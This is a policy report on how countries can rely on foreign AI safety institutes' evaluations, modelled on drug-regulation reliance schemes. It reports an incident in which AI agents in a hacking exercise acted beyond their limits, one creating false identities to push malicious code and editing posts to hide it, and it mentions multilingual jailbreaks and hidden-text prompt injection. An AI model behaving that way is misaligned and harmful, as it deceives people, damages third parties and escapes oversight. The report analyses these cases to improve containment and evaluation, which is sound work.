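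Independence is harder to score. Stein and colleagues count public bodies among the most independent auditors, which is reasonable if the main worry is that a developer will influence the result. But a ministry relying on another country's institute also has to worry about influence from that country's government. It could ask who can delay or edit a report, and whether the institute has ever published something that embarrassed a company from its own country. The White House reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models from the British institute, which suggests that governments will sometimes interfere with evaluations.

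An institute also holds unreleased models and detailed descriptions of how to misuse them, so an examiner should check its security, perhaps by hiring a team to try to break in. Containment means preventing a model under test from doing harm outside the institute. To test this, the examiner could place a decoy server just beyond the permitted network and record whether the model reached it and how long the staff took to notice.

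### The British institute's incident

Containment became a practical concern in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the British institute ran 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. The institute gave the models internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

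In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute has found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided.

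The incident reflects badly on the institute's laboratory practice. The behaviour began on 25 July, but staff noticed it only on the 28th, when general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. The institute had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

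It made another mistake that matters more to anyone who uses its results. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. A failure in such a run is weak evidence about the model's hacking ability, and rule-breaking in it may be weak evidence about how the model would behave on an ordinary task. The faulty prompts do not explain all the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

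The institute's response is a reason to trust it more. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, reviewed all 122, and informed GitHub, where most of the activity took place. It then published an account that included its own mistakes. It is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR, the private evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in their own tests at around the same time, so the problem was not limited to Britain. An institute that has reported no incidents may have better containment, or it may not have looked, and drug regulators face the same uncertainty about hospitals that report no side effects.

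A relying state should therefore lower its opinion of the institute's containment, at least as it was in July, and raise its opinion of the institute's honesty. A single grade would hide that difference, so the WHO's treatment of Singapore is a better model. An examiner could list the British institute for its tests of safeguards but withhold listing for hacking tests with live internet access until the new monitoring had caught an escape staged to test it. The tax ministry could keep using the institute's report about hidden instructions but should ask whether anyone had checked that the test tasks worked as intended.

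### How often, and at whose expense

Five years would be far too long for such a listing to last. An institute that was good at eliciting the abilities of last year's models may be poor at it with this year's, and the British institute's view of internet access went out of date within a few model generations. A yearly test on a new model would be more useful than a thorough examination every five years. It would also have to take much less staff time than the WHO's examination, because six people for a year would be a large share of a small institute's technical staff.

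The examiners would probably have to come from the institutes themselves, as the WHO's assessors come from other regulators. But there are far fewer AI institutes than drug regulators, so each institute would soon be assessing its own assessors. Outside experts from universities or private evaluators could help if they did not depend on the developers for money or access.

Until such a scheme exists, the tax ministry can do a small check of its own. It could ask the institute for the tasks, settings and logs from a test of an open-weight model, and have its technicians rerun 50 of the tasks. If the institute reported a success rate of 60 percent and the model succeeded on 28 of the 50 in the rerun, the results would agree well enough. If it succeeded on only 18, the ministry should ask why before relying on anything else the institute had published. The check would catch careless reporting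 but not weak elicitation, because the technicians would use the institute's own prompts.

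## Reviews written for other countries' decisions

Even a competent institute may not have tested what a foreign ministry most needs to know, such as how well a model handles the local languages and tax code. Drug reviews have a similar gap. Companies usually ask a strong regulator to review a drug because they want to sell it in that regulator's market. A treatment for sleeping sickness, which people catch only in Africa, might therefore never get such a review. Three schemes help fill this gap by having strong reviewers assess products mainly for use in other countries.

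### WHO prequalification

Prequalification began in 1987, when the WHO agreed with UNICEF to assess whether the vaccines UNICEF bought for poorer countries were acceptable. The WHO added medicines in 2001, in response to HIV, and later diagnostic tests, mosquito nets and snake antivenoms. The scheme is based on the WHO's constitution, the support of its member states and its arrangements with buyers. It gives the WHO no power over national markets, and the WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) states that the organisation "is not a regulatory authority".

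Manufacturers from any country can apply, but only for the kinds of product the WHO has invited. It draws up the invitations with UN buyers and its own disease programmes, so the blood-pressure tablet would probably not qualify. For each medicine, two assessors review the quality data and two review the efficacy data, and one of each pair checks the other's report, according to WHO guidance. Two-thirds of the assessors at recent sessions came from low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The WHO carried out 186 inspections in 2025, 135 of them on site.

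If a product passes, the WHO adds it to a public list. The listing shows buyers that the product met the WHO's standards and that the WHO is still monitoring it. Each national regulator still decides whether the product can be sold in its country, usually using the WHO's reports. By the end of 2025 the WHO had listed about 1,750 products, a few of them only for emergencies. The total includes 759 medicines and active ingredients, 175 vaccines and 602 pieces of equipment such as vaccine refrigerators and syringes.

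### A European opinion for use outside Europe

Article 58 of the EU's 2004 medicines regulation lets the EMA give a scientific opinion on a medicine intended only for markets outside the EU. The procedure has been called EU-M4all (EU-Medicines for all) since 2017. EMA (2026) sets out the conditions in procedural advice updated in August. The medicine should prevent or treat a disease of major public health interest. The company must name the countries where it plans to sell the medicine, but it need not be based in Europe. A company that also wants to sell in the EU can file a second application in parallel.

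The EMA's usual scientific committee does the review, normally on the same timetable as for European medicines. The WHO nominates experts, including some from regulators in the target countries. They comment on the draft assessment reports and can attend the committee's meetings but cannot vote. *Understanding EU-M4all* (Harvey, 2025) reports that experts from the regulators of Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uganda, Vietnam, Zambia and Zimbabwe took part in the committee's review of lenacapavir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV infection.

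The opinion weighs benefits against risks for the people who would use the medicine, so two regulators can agree about the trial results and still reach different conclusions. In its main trials, the dapivirine vaginal ring cut women's risk of HIV infection by roughly 30 percent, much less than daily pills can when women take them reliably. In 2020 the EMA gave a positive opinion for women who cannot use or get the pills. The ring's developer withdrew its American application the following year, after the FDA indicated that the data were unlikely to support approval given the other options American women had.

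The European Commission does not turn the opinion into a decision, so the opinion does not authorise the medicine, even in Europe. It can still get the medicine onto the WHO's prequalification list without further review. In June, EMA (2026) listed 12 opinions in force and six that had lapsed or been withdrawn. Harvey counts about 400 national authorisations based on these opinions, in more than 115 countries.

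### American approval for drugs Americans cannot buy

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which the State Department runs, has bought HIV medicines for poorer countries since 2004. It wanted cheap generic versions, but American patents kept many of these off the US market. American law already allowed such drugs to receive tentative approval. According to FDA guidance, a company receives this when its drug meets the requirements for approval but patents or other exclusive rights prevent its sale in the United States.

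Generic manufacturers from any country can apply. The FDA's list of products that PEPFAR still needs, *Antiretroviral Drug Products Needed for Use Under PEPFAR* (2025), includes a children's tablet that combines three drugs. FDA staff review applications against American standards. *Registering medicines for low-income countries*, a comparison of the three schemes, notes that this one ends in an approval, while the other two end in recommendations. But the approval has no legal force in Zambia, where the national regulator still has to decide.

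According to ContagionLive's *FDA Releases Analysis of HIV Drug Approval Program for Low-Income Countries*, an FDA study counted 260 applications under the programme, of which the agency had approved 216. These covered 272 products, of which 231 were still active. The count is not current, and the FDA was still issuing tentative approvals under the programme in 2026.

PEPFAR itself is less secure. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, then exempted lifesaving HIV treatment. In a strategy published that September, it promised to maintain spending on medicines and other supplies until September 2026 and to shift the cost gradually to the recipient governments. Kenya signed the first of the resulting agreements in December 2025. A government that buys its own HIV drugs can decide whether to require an FDA review, so companies may have less reason to ask for one.

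### Why the European scheme has few users

Companies have a reason to use the WHO and FDA schemes because large buyers require the review. PEPFAR could buy only antiretroviral drugs that the FDA had approved or tentatively approved (FDA, 2022). The WHO estimates that prequalification has allowed donors to spend about $3.5 billion on safe and effective products. Passing the review can open a market a generic manufacturer could not otherwise enter.

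EU-M4all is not tied to any particular buyer of medicines. In its first decade only eight products completed the procedure, which EMA's *Improving the perception and use of the Article 58 procedure* (2015) called disappointing. Consultants held 48 interviews to find out why. Companies doubted the benefits, and many found the fees too high. Some regulators had never heard of the procedure, or thought it a lower grade of review because it did not lead to European approval. National regulators decided no faster than they did after other trusted approvals, and the EMA and the WHO coordinated poorly. Also, few new medicines were intended only for poorer countries.

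The EMA has since stopped charging annual fees for these products. Yet the dates on its list show only ten positive opinions between 2016 and June 2026, compared with eight in the previous eleven years. The lack of a buyer and of suitable medicines is probably a bigger obstacle than the fees were. The number of authorisations following these opinions has still grown. EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union* reports 142 authorisations in 91 countries by 2020, and Harvey's total five years later was about three times as high.

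*Navigating facilitated regulatory pathways during a disease X pandemic* explains that Switzerland's regulator runs a similar scheme but grants a full Swiss authorisation, even if nobody will use the product in Switzerland. This addresses the suspicion that reviews written for other countries are second-rate.

Each scheme also needs funding. Since 2017, more than 500 manufacturers have paid the WHO $144 million in prequalification fees, and donors such as the Gates Foundation and the Global Fund also contribute. The fees have not risen since then, although the work has grown, and the WHO plans a new fee model for January 2028. In 2025, as governments cut aid, the WHO's regulation and prequalification department lost 35 experienced staff. The EMA is better protected because EU law lets it spend resources for other countries' benefit, which *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive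 to the innovative industry* describes as an advantage.

### An AI opinion written for Kenya

An AI institute could offer something similar, although this extrapolates from medicines. Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants nurses and clinical officers to use a frontier model for second opinions on diagnoses, and asks the British institute to evaluate it for that purpose. The institute could reuse its general results on the model and add tests for Kenya.

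Language would be an obvious addition. Staff might write in English and Swahili, while patients describe their symptoms in Dholuo or Kikuyu. Safeguards can also fail in languages that developers have tested less. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 refused nearly all harmful requests in English, but answered 79 percent of them when the researchers could try each request in several languages, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. Newer models may do much better, but tests in English would not show whether they do in Dholuo.

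The opinion would also have to compare the model with what Kenyan patients get now. A 2025 study by Korom and colleagues offers some evidence. It covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, and clinicians who had an OpenAI-based assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. A London hospital with specialists on site might gain less from the same model, much as American women had less need of the dapivirine ring. OpenAI and the company that owns the clinics ran the Nairobi study together, so a ministry would have good reason to want an independent review as well.

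The tests of safeguards would be based on how clinics work. Testers could check whether the model reveals one patient's record to another, recommends a drug the clinic does not stock, or gives a confident answer when a child's weight is missing from the notes. They could also check whether tired staff catch its mistakes, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

The institute might conclude that the model is acceptable as a second check on adult diagnoses in English and Swahili if a clinician makes the decision, but not for calculating children's doses. It would name the version and settings it tested and say that it had not tested Dholuo. Like an EMA opinion, the review would not authorise the model's use, and the ministry would still have to decide whether the benefits justified the cost and what to do if the supplier withdrew the model.

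Speed would be a problem, because medicines prequalified in 2025 took a median of 473 days, and by then a frontier model would be several versions out of date. The WHO prequalified lenacapavir in 36 days by relying on an earlier review. An AI institute would likewise have to rely on earlier reviews and limit its new work to what was specific to Kenya.

### Who would ask and who would pay

Under the medicines schemes, the drug company applies for the review. In AI the best applicant may be the firm that builds the clinic software on top of a frontier model. A few African health contracts could matter as much to that firm as donor orders do to a generic manufacturer, while the frontier developer might hardly notice them. Several ministries could publish a list of the uses they want evaluated, as the FDA does for the HIV drugs that PEPFAR needs. A ministry could also apply itself, but the institute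 would then need the developer's cooperation for any test that required more than ordinary access to the model.

Suppose an opinion takes 20 months of staff time at $15,000 a month, plus $100,000 for clinicians, translators and computing, for a total of $400,000. If Kenya bought the software for 20,000 health workers at $20 a month each, it would spend $4.8 million a year, so the opinion would cost about 8 percent of the first year's contract. A supplier might accept a fee of that size if several countries would use the opinion, but probably not for a single small country. The supplier would have to owe the fee whatever the result, so that the institute had no financial reason to approve. The supplier should also pay in advance. The WHO has billed manufacturers for annual fees in arrears, and some have paid late, in part or not at all.

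Donors could provide some of the purchasing power. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The foundation could require an independent opinion before clinics used a model, though OpenAI would then be paying for a review of its own product. Development banks could attach the same condition to loans for digital health systems. Neighbouring governments could also buy together.

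This would still be weaker than the donors' influence over the makers of generic HIV drugs, because frontier developers earn most of their money in richer countries and can do without these contracts. A nurse can also use a free chatbot on a phone, whatever the ministry buys. The requirement would therefore most affect specialised software that connects to patient records, where a mistake or a leak could also do the most damage.

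### The home government's priorities

A British institute answers to British ministers, who may see little reason to spend its time on Kenyan clinics. Ministers could end the work whenever they wanted the staff elsewhere, unless the institute had a legal mandate like the EMA's. They might also have reasons to influence the result. The EU gains little by misjudging a drug for sleeping sickness, but a government might want to protect a domestic AI company or keep quiet about a weakness that its intelligence services could exploit.

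Joint review partly addresses this problem. Regulators from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda took part in the EMA's review of fexinidazole, a treatment for sleeping sickness, according to *Development and Introduction of Fexinidazole into the Global Human African Trypanosomiasis Program*. Two advice meetings about the main trial had also led to proposals for further studies in a wider range of patients, so the review process influenced the evidence as well as the EMA's opinion. The Congolese regulator authorised the drug six weeks after that opinion.

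In the same way, Kenyan clinicians could write test cases before the British institute began testing, see the logs afterwards and publish any disagreement. The institute would find it much harder to leave out an awkward result if Kenyan staff had watched the test. Members of the evaluation network have already run joint tests in several languages, so they have met the practical difficulties before.

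However, a seat in the review would not oblige the institute to start a review or stop its government from blocking publication. The EMA's outside experts have no vote, and the company only has to send them the dossier's administrative forms and summaries, not the full trial data. Kenya would need more than that, and a publication date agreed in advance. The EMA publishes a report even when its opinion is negative or the company withdraws, and an AI institute could promise the same. Kenya could also prefer an institute from a country without a stake in the developer, although the developer's government might still try to limit that institute's access, as the White House reportedly did with the British institute. If the British institute lost interest, Kenya could take its clinicians' test cases to another one.

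## Access to the evidence and company consent

Kenya's health ministry would need the logs of a British AI test as well as its conclusions, just as a small medicines regulator needs to know why a foreign reviewer accepted a factory or a trial. Much of the evidence behind such a decision belongs to the drug company. Under a WHO procedure, national regulators can receive it in confidence, but only if the company consents.

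### The WHO's collaborative procedure

The WHO first piloted its collaborative registration procedure in June 2012, for medicines it had prequalified. The current text, by WHO (2016), also covers vaccines. If an Indian manufacturer has a prequalified HIV tablet and wants to sell it in Zambia, the steps are as follows:

1. Zambia's regulator signs an agreement to keep the WHO's material confidential and to use it only for registering and monitoring the product. It names up to three officials who may open the files. Each signs a personal undertaking that remains binding after they leave the job.
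2. The manufacturer applies to the regulator with the same technical data that the WHO reviewed, and signs a form allowing the WHO to share its reports with Zambia. It needs a separate form for every other country.
3. The regulator decides whether to use the procedure for this tablet.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the manufacturer's consent, the WHO gives the named officials its full assessment and inspection reports, and any laboratory results, through a restricted website.
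5. The regulator makes its decision within 90 days, and normally within 60. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions.
6. Within a further 30 days, the regulator reports its decision to the WHO and the manufacturer, and explains any departure from the WHO's conclusions.

A refusal counts as a departure, as does approval with a different dose, warning or shelf life, but a new brand name or a translated leaflet does not. Zambia can still disagree, but it has to give reasons, which the WHO can use to improve its own reviews.

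The WHO asks regulators not to reassess data it has already assessed thoroughly, and to concentrate on sameness and local conditions.

The firm that makes a tablet's active ingredient may keep part of its process secret even from the tablet's manufacturer. The manufacturer's consent does not cover that part, which the WHO can share only if the ingredient firm agrees. According to DCVMN (2021), a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries, the procedure covers only recently prequalified vaccines, because earlier WHO reports may not meet current reporting standards. The manufacturer can withdraw at any time, after which the regulator must stop using the reports but may keep copies in its archive.

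### Reports from other regulators

The WHO prequalifies some medicines because a trusted regulator has already approved them, so it has no full reports of its own to share. A parallel procedure, the WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018), covers products that a stringent regulatory authority has approved, whether or not the WHO has prequalified them.

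Here the company asks the reference authority for the assessment and inspection reports and, where necessary, for permission to pass them on. The authority should respond within 30 days, and the company then has 90 days to apply abroad. It may add a "bridging report", which explains why benefits and risks found in, say, European patients should also apply in the new country. The national regulator then has 90 days to decide. Because it receives the reports from the applicant, it can ask the reference authority to confirm that they are genuine.

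In April 2025 the WHO published guidance on how national regulators should run these procedures, as Annex 7 of its Technical Report Series 1060. *WHO consults on collaborative registration procedures guideline* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that the draft covered both versions and updated guidance from 2019. The final text sets out principles and the essential parts of a registration system. *WHO: TRS 1060 regulatory Guidelines published* also lists practical aids, including sample information for applicants, additions to the screening checklist and a model letter for later changes. These aids matter because a regulator that signs a confidentiality agreement may still put the application in the same queue as all the others.

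### What public reports leave out

Public assessment reports normally lack the detail a regulator needs for a decision, according to the WHO, so the full versions have to include commercially sensitive data. A public report on the blood-pressure tablet might say that impurities were within acceptable limits. The full report would name the impurity that rose in one batch, give the limit the assessors accepted and record the company's explanation. An assessor in Accra needs those figures to check sameness. The WHO adds that some public reports contain a lot of summarised information, which can still help a regulator with few staff.

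The 2018 procedure requires partly redacted reports to indicate clearly the nature and scope of anything missing. AI institutes could adopt this rule with little effort. If a report said that the institute had removed 40 transcripts of successful attacks, a ministry would at least know that the attacks had succeeded. Without such a note, it might assume that none had. Some developers already have policies on redaction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists redaction scope and transparency among the recent changes to the company's safety policy.

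### Why a company would agree

Drug companies consent because they want to sell their drugs. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* promises them a shorter wait for registration and less duplicated paperwork. A company that refuses can still go through the ordinary national review, but it cannot sell the drug until that review is finished.

A model developer usually has no such wait, because people in the country already use its service. Suppose 200,000 people in the tax authority's country pay $20 a month for a frontier model, bringing the developer $48 million a year. If a contract with the tax authority would add $1 million, the ministry can withhold only about 2 percent of what the developer could earn there, whereas a medicines regulator can withhold everything a company could earn from a medicine in its country.

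The developer may still consent if doing so is easy. The foreign institute has already written its report, and signing a consent form takes less work than answering the same questions from thirty ministries. A bank supervisor or health ministry could also make access to the report a condition of using the model in its sector, so refusing would put more of the developer's revenue at risk.

A ministry with a contract should not copy the WHO's rule on withdrawal, because a supplier could then cancel its consent after an unflattering finding, when the ministry most needs the report. The contract could instead let the ministry keep using the report for as long as it uses the model.

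AI has an advantage over medicines here because an institute produces its own evidence, so it can test a public model and publish the results without using any of the developer's secrets. Consent matters most for tests that happen before release or need special access, because the institute's freedom to share those results depends on its agreement with the developer.

### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

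A drug company's secrets are mostly valuable to competitors and counterfeiters. A report on an AI model may also contain instructions for causing harm, such as the exact wording that gets past a safeguard. The developer can consent to the institute revealing the developer's own secrets, but it cannot consent on behalf of the people a criminal might attack using that wording.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute addresses this problem in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of several papers by members of the evaluation network. According to AISI's summary, the paper argues for maximum transparency about why and how evaluators ran a test, and "selective disclosure" of the rest. To prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data, evaluators would withhold sensitive material, such as test data on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and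 what they had learned about breaking safeguards.

These two reasons call for different treatment. The institute can replace leaked test questions with new ones. If a working attack leaks, the developer may be able to block it in a closed model, but nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open one. An institute could therefore release some attack details after a repair, as security researchers often do with software flaws, and withhold others indefinitely.

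The developer should not be the only judge of what is too dangerous to share, because it has a commercial reason to describe an embarrassing result as a security risk. The institute could decide instead, after hearing the developer's objections. The following division extends the Canadian approach to relying states and is an extrapolation:

| Material | Main reason to hold it back | Possible readers |
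|---|---|---|
| Success rates, uncertainty, model version and settings | Usually none | Everyone |
| Test questions and ordinary transcripts | Developers might train on them | Named officials in relying states |
| System prompt, filter design and training details | Trade secrets, some of them useful to attackers | Named officials, if the developer agrees |
| Wording of attacks that still work | Misuse | The developer and a few security specialists |
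| Details of weapons-related tests | Misuse, with little chance of repair | The institute and its own government |

The tax ministry could manage without the last two rows if it got a good description of their contents. Suppose the institute tested 300 scanned letters containing instructions in nearly invisible type, and 6 of them made the model reveal another person's file. If the ministry knows the type of attack and the 2 percent success rate, it can filter out faint text or restrict the model's searches without seeing the six letters.

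An AI version of the WHO's sixth step would also be useful. If the ministry found that an attack that failed in English worked in a local language, it could report this to the institute, which could warn other countries. But the WHO's time limits are too long for AI. The WHO allows 30 days to share a report and 90 to decide, while OpenAI made its last five releases or updates in 75 days.

### What the testers could see

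A reader of an AI evaluation also has to know how much access the testers had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then propose three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. Testers can put questions to the model and read the answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
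- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Testers can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Testers can examine the internal workings in full and fine-tune the model.

Charnock and colleagues think these levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which does not spell out what each standard requires. More access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and extra time lets them repeat tests and correct faulty ones. Testers often get days rather than weeks. The British institute and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

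Labelling a report with its access level would help foreign readers. Failing to find hacking ability after four days at AL1 is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it than failing to find it after five weeks at AL3. But a single label could hide uneven access, such as full access to the model for only three days, so a report should state the model access, the information provided and the time allowed separately.

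Developers worry that wider access could expose their secrets or let someone misuse the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, sort these dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- tampering with it;
- getting round its safeguards;
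- accidental exposure;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

They rate how severe each danger is for six kinds of access, and assign countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. The work draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported it, and people from frontier labs took part, so it probably reflects developers' concerns well. It covers private and independent evaluators of closed models, but not government regulators.

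A ministry that only reads a report poses far fewer of these dangers than an evaluator, because the report doesn't contain the model. The main remaining dangers are accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that lasts longer than it should. The WHO's procedure already has simple controls for all three: named readers, personal access codes, and access that ends when an official leaves. These would probably be enough to protect trade secrets and test questions, but they would be too weak for working attacks, which foreign intelligence services might try to steal from whichever ministry had the worst security.

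### The Paris Declaration

Some governments and companies have now promised to publish part of this material. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries signed the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

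In the text on Government.nl, the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them. They also agree to create a shared public repository, which could include methods for attacking safeguards, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. They want the evaluation network to help make methods and results accessible to countries in different regions. Separately, the developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

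This is the most useful promise so far for a country without an institute, because the country would not need a confidentiality agreement or a contract to read the repository. Sierra Leone is the signatory that most resembles such a country. But the declaration sets no date for the repository, does not define "non-sensitive" and names no one to decide what the word covers. A developer could therefore withhold trade secrets, dangerous details or information that would bring bad publicity by calling them sensitive. The declaration also has no second tier of access for officials who need more than the public version. Such access is the main thing the WHO's procedure provides.

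Only four of the evaluation network's ten members signed, and the United States and Kenya did not. Google, Meta and SpaceX did not sign either, so the standard format may not cover several of the most widely used models.

### When the White House asked British testers to wait

Even a willing developer and a capable institute may be unable to cooperate if the developer's government objects. This happened to the British institute in September and October 2026, after the US government had taken increasing control over the summer of who could use new American models.

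The June export-control order, which also cut off Dutch users, led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The government then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Washington had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic later got permission to restore access to its models, but by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

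In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a set of American organisations. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the model to the British institute, and that this was the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week.

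On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so the account no longer depends only on American sources. Both companies declined to comment.

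The stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense if a model can find flaws in software that the US government uses. But Britain uses much of the same software, and its institute might have found some of the flaws sooner. The senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

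The White House reportedly dropped the request within three weeks. The *Telegraph* reported the change on 11 October, saying that developers could again give the institute early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that British lobbying, led by the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, helped bring this about and that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reversal is less well established than the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relies on the *Telegraph* and includes no comment from the White House or the companies.

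Britain got its access back because it had a minister who could lobby Washington and an institute that the developers wanted to work with. A state that relies on British reports has neither, and would have had no report. The delay would do less damage when the model is on public sale, since the institute can test it anyway. It could not test Mythos 5.1 that way, or a version of any model that lacks safety filters.

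### Whether medicines have a counterpart

The closest counterpart in medicines is the reference authority's control over its own reports. Under the WHO's 2018 procedure, each authority sets the conditions for sharing its reports, and a company may need the authority's permission. If the EMA refused, Ghana's regulator would lose the benefit of the European review. But the company could still send its trial data and tablets to the regulator for a full review. The EMA has no general power to stop a company from showing its own evidence to a foreign regulator.

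Governments sometimes block shipments of a medicine. In March 2021 Italy used an EU export scheme to stop 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine from going to Australia. Australia's regulator had already reviewed the evidence and approved the vaccine, so the block affected only the supply of doses. With a closed AI model, one government order can stop both testing and use, because testers and customers depend on access that the developer controls.

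A contract offers partial protection. The tax ministry could require its supplier to give a named foreign institute access to each new version unless the law forbids it. An export-control order would override that clause, but a request without legal force, like the one in September, would not. The clause would also give the developer a reason to refuse such a request.

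## Work-sharing between regulators and joint testing of AI models

In work-sharing, two or more authorities divide a regulatory task or do it jointly, and then each makes its own decision. The WHO counts this as a form of reliance because each partner uses the others' work. An authority that relies on a foreign review usually receives the report after the reviewers have made up their minds, when it can no longer influence what they examine. Work-sharing partners do part of the review themselves, so they have a say in what it covers and can still put further questions to the company.

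### One application, several reviewers

Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland began sharing reviews in 2007, and the United Kingdom joined them in 2021. The group is now called the Access Consortium. Companies often apply for approval in mid-sized markets like these only after applying in the United States and Europe, and a joint review gives them a reason to apply sooner.

Suppose the maker of the blood-pressure tablet wants to sell it in Australia, Canada and Switzerland. The company tells the three regulators some months before applying, and they agree on who will review what. It then files the same scientific data with all three at about the same time, adding each country's own forms and leaflet. Australia might review the manufacturing data, Switzerland the animal studies and Canada the trials in people. Each regulator sends its draft report to the other two for comment. They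 merge their questions into one list, so the company has to explain only once why, for example, an impurity rose in one batch. Each regulator separately handles questions that matter only to its own country, such as the wording of its leaflet.

Each regulator then decides under its own law. All three might accept Canada's finding that older patients fainted more often and still act on it differently. Canada could require a lower starting dose for these patients, Australia could require only a warning, and Switzerland could refuse to approve the tablet for them. The first new drug approved through this work-sharing was apalutamide, for prostate cancer, which Australia and Canada both authorised in July 2018.

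Each partner gives up some control over timing, since a late Swiss report would delay the other two. The partners also depend on one another's competence, as when a Canadian assessor reads only the Swiss report on the animal studies.

The FDA set up Project Orbis for cancer drugs in 2019 and permanently leads it. It coordinates the reviews, and regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have joined them. If a company files abroad within about 30 days of its American application, these partners can review the drug alongside the FDA and perhaps decide at the same time. If it files much later, they have less chance to influence the review. In one version of the scheme, the FDA only shares reviews it has already completed, which is ordinary reliance. The partners see important cancer drugs early, but the project could hardly continue without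 the FDA, whereas the Access Consortium could lose any one member and continue.

### Joint reviews in Africa

Several African regulators have too few assessors to take on a whole part of a dossier. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* (Ngum, Mashingia and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the region and found that South Sudan's regulator had four assessors, while mainland Tanzania's had 50. The East African scheme therefore gives most of the initial work to the stronger agencies and brings all the agencies together to discuss it.

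Tanzania's mainland regulator receives the application and checks that it is complete. Two regulators finish a first review by day 65, and assessors from all seven agencies in the scheme meet by day 90. Uganda leads the factory inspection. The company may face up to three rounds of questions, each expected to last about 180 days. If one round is enough, the assessors' recommendation goes to the regional secretariat by day 270, and the company should have the final version by day 300. It then has until day 360 to apply to each country where it wants to sell the drug, and each regulator should decide within another 90 working days.

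The southern African scheme, ZAZIBONA, is named after Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, which started it in 2013. It now covers the 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community, nine of them as active members, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024). A company starts by applying to at least two countries and paying each of them. One regulator writes the assessment report, another checks it, and assessors from the active members discuss it. Each country then sends the company the combined list of questions and makes its own decision.

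In West Africa, joint assessments began in 2019 with assessors from seven countries. A different regulator takes the lead every two years. After a regional recommendation, a company has up to two years to apply nationally. The scheme was meant to serve all 15 members of the regional bloc, but Burkina Faso, one of the seven countries, left the bloc with Mali and Niger in January 2025.

A favourable regional opinion does not put a drug on sale in any of the three regions, mainly for legal reasons. EU legislation makes a central authorisation valid in every member state, while Sithole and colleagues found no binding framework behind the African recommendations. National regulators also charge their own fees, and some, such as Zimbabwe's, depend heavily on that income. A regional authorisation that replaced national applications would leave them short of money unless they got a share of a regional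 fee.

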